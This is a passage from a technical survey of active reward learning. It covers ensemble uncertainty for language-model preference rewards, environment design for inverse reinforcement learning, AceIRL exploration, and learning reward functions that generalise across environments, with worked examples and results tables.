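Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons, usually between two responses to the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks called reward heads. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features, and each head predicts a reward from them. The mean of these predictions is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gives upper and lower bounds on the reward for each response.

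This measure can include a part of the reward that comparisons can't identify. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the comparisons between those responses. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The standard deviation is 1.5 for each response, so the ranges within one standard deviation of the means, 2 to 5 and 1 to 4, overlap. But both heads give the first response a reward exactly 1 higher than the second. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore zero, and that is the relevant number for choosing between responses. Training may still keep such offsets small, even though the comparisons don't constrain them.

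Freezing the language model prevents the heads from representing uncertainty about features that the model leaves out. Fixing the features in Bayesian REX has the same drawback.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty about the parameters of a neural reward model and update it after each answer. On two collections of control tasks, they report better calibration and sample efficiency than other Bayesian methods for neural networks, with less computing time. Their method reduces the computation needed to sample reward models, which any of these query rules can use. The designer still has to choose the rule, and reducing uncertainty about the network parameters is a poor goal, because many different settings produce the same reward function.

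### Preparing for a set of environments

If the designer can list the environments in which the apprentice may have to act, the learner can compute the value loss in each of them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use the list to choose where the expert should demonstrate. For an environment $T$ from a set $\mathcal{T}$, they take the expected loss of the best available policy and then look for the environment where this is largest:

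$$\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T} \mid D\right].$$

In the action-or-state example, the expected loss is 0 when $a$ leads to X and 0.5 when the transitions are swapped, so the rule selects the swapped environment for the demonstration. It also avoids environments where the agent can't reach the goal, because every policy does equally badly there and the loss is zero.

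Planning with the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss in every environment in the set. So if the largest loss is at most $\epsilon$, an apprentice that plans with the mean reward has an expected loss of at most $\epsilon$ in each of them. If the largest loss is zero, the apprentice's policy is optimal in all of them. These results don't cover environments outside the set.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried the rule in mazes with three goals and several patches of lava, where the learner could move the obstacles. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also didn't reveal all the goals, and sometimes made the maze unsolvable.

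For larger problems, they combined the rule with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network without a posterior, so they used the separate reward estimates from each round in place of posterior samples. The learner saw 50 demonstrations in total and then had to plan in ten new environments, which differed in their walls or in physical properties such as gravity. A score of 100 means expert performance and 0 means random behaviour.

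| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

In the two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments scored slightly higher than chosen ones, though the differences are within the margin of error. The improvement over a single environment in those tasks came from using varied environments, not from choosing them well. Choosing environments did help in the maze and the swimming task, but in the swimming task simply copying the expert's actions scored 130, because the same movements worked in every version.

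The worst case can also give too much weight to an unlikely environment. If the swap in the action-or-state example has a 1% chance of happening, it contributes 0.005 to the average loss but still determines the maximum. A designer who can estimate how likely each environment is could use the average instead. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment, and it may not learn a reward that generalises to others. They suggest extending it in a similar way.

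### When the learner doesn't know the transitions

All the measures so far assume that the learner knows where each action leads. Even a perfectly reliable expert can mislead a learner that lacks this knowledge. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who values a treasure more than a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach.

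Suppose the carrot is worth 1 and its path succeeds 90% of the time, while the treasure is worth 5 and its path succeeds 10% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, so the expert recommends the carrot. A learner that assumes both paths always succeed would infer that the carrot is worth more. If repairs then raised the treasure path's success rate to 90%, the learner would still go for the carrot and get an expected reward of 0.9 instead of 4.5.

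Their algorithm, AceIRL, explores the environment while it observes the expert's recommendations. It needs no prior over rewards. Instead, it computes an error bound $C_h(s,a)$ for the reward of each action at each time step $h$, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits. It then adds up these bounds along possible futures:

$$E_h(s,a) = C_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} E_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

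with a cap at the largest possible return. $\hat P$ is the current estimate of the transition probabilities, so uncertainty about a state that the agent can hardly reach counts for little. A simple version of AceIRL goes wherever $E$ is largest. The full version considers only policies that could still be optimal, and picks the exploration policy that should reduce their uncertainty most. Both stop when four times the error bound at the start is at most the required accuracy $\epsilon$.

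With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ time steps and a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$, the number of samples needed grows at most as $H^5 R_{\max}^2 SA/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That matches the bound for a learner that can sample any state directly. In an experiment with four paths, the full version needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and 24,200 for the simple version. Methods that could sample any state directly needed fewer than 2,000, so having to travel to each state still greatly increased the number of samples needed in practice. In three smaller tasks, the full version and random exploration differed little.

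The guarantee applies only to the environment the learner explored. In the action-or-state example, AceIRL would discover that $a$ leads to X and stop with both rewards still possible.

Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which the agent knows the reward but has to learn the transitions. Their rule maximises the information gain about the trajectory that the optimal policy would follow. They argue against reducing the entropy of the whole optimal policy, because a policy specifies actions even for states that the agent never visits. The same reasoning supports weighting states by how often the apprentice visits them, as the weighted version of PAC-EIG does. But a change in the environment can change which states the apprentice visits.

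### When the reward itself is the goal

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Suppose a mouse always turns left at a junction and finds food there. A biologist wants to know whether the mouse values the food or has merely come to favour turning left. As in the action-or-state example, both explanations predict the same behaviour in this maze. A measure of uncertainty based on policies or value loss would be zero, even though the biologist's question is unanswered. The biologist needs a measure of uncertainty about the reward, and should choose the next experiment by its expected information gain about the reward. Moving the food to the right would be an informative experiment.

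Rules that focus on policies can work badly for a biologist who wants an accurate reward function, though they suit an apprentice who only needs a good policy. In the corridor task with the swimming robot, IDRL found much better policies than the other rules but did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall.

The same argument applies when nobody knows where the apprentice will have to act. If the learned reward differs from the true one by at most $\eta$ on every transition, the value of any fixed policy under the two rewards differs by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. An apprentice that plans with the learned reward therefore loses at most

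$$\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions. No measure computed in a single environment can give such a guarantee.

However, with $\gamma = 0.9$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 requires every reward to be accurate to within 0.025. In the six-cell grid, the learner would have to know $m$ to that accuracy, whereas for the existing map it only needs to know whether $m$ is above $-1.71$. Demonstrations from one environment often can't provide this accuracy, however many there are. The learner would need varied environments or comparisons between fragments.

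Even a learner that must be ready for every environment doesn't need to know everything about the reward. In tasks that end after one step, with a reward that depends only on the outcome, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the best action. Any other change to the rewards changes the best action in some environment, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Suppose the rewards for three outcomes are either 0, 0.4 and 1 or 0, 0.6 and 1. If one action guarantees the middle outcome and the other gives an even chance of the best or the worst, the gamble is better under the first set of rewards and the sure thing is better under the second. A learner that only compares how rewards rank the outcomes would miss this difference.

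Raw parameter variance is therefore a poor measure even when the future is unknown, because part of it may come from the scale and the constant. The learner should fix both before measuring how much the remaining rewards differ.

Designers also usually know something about future use. A designer who expects a different robot arm or a flooded route can test the loss in those environments, and the results of Ellis and colleagues suggest that such knowledge reduces the number of questions needed. Wilde and colleagues likewise found that measuring error by the quality of the resulting paths gave better predictions for other scenarios than measuring it by the similarity of the weights.
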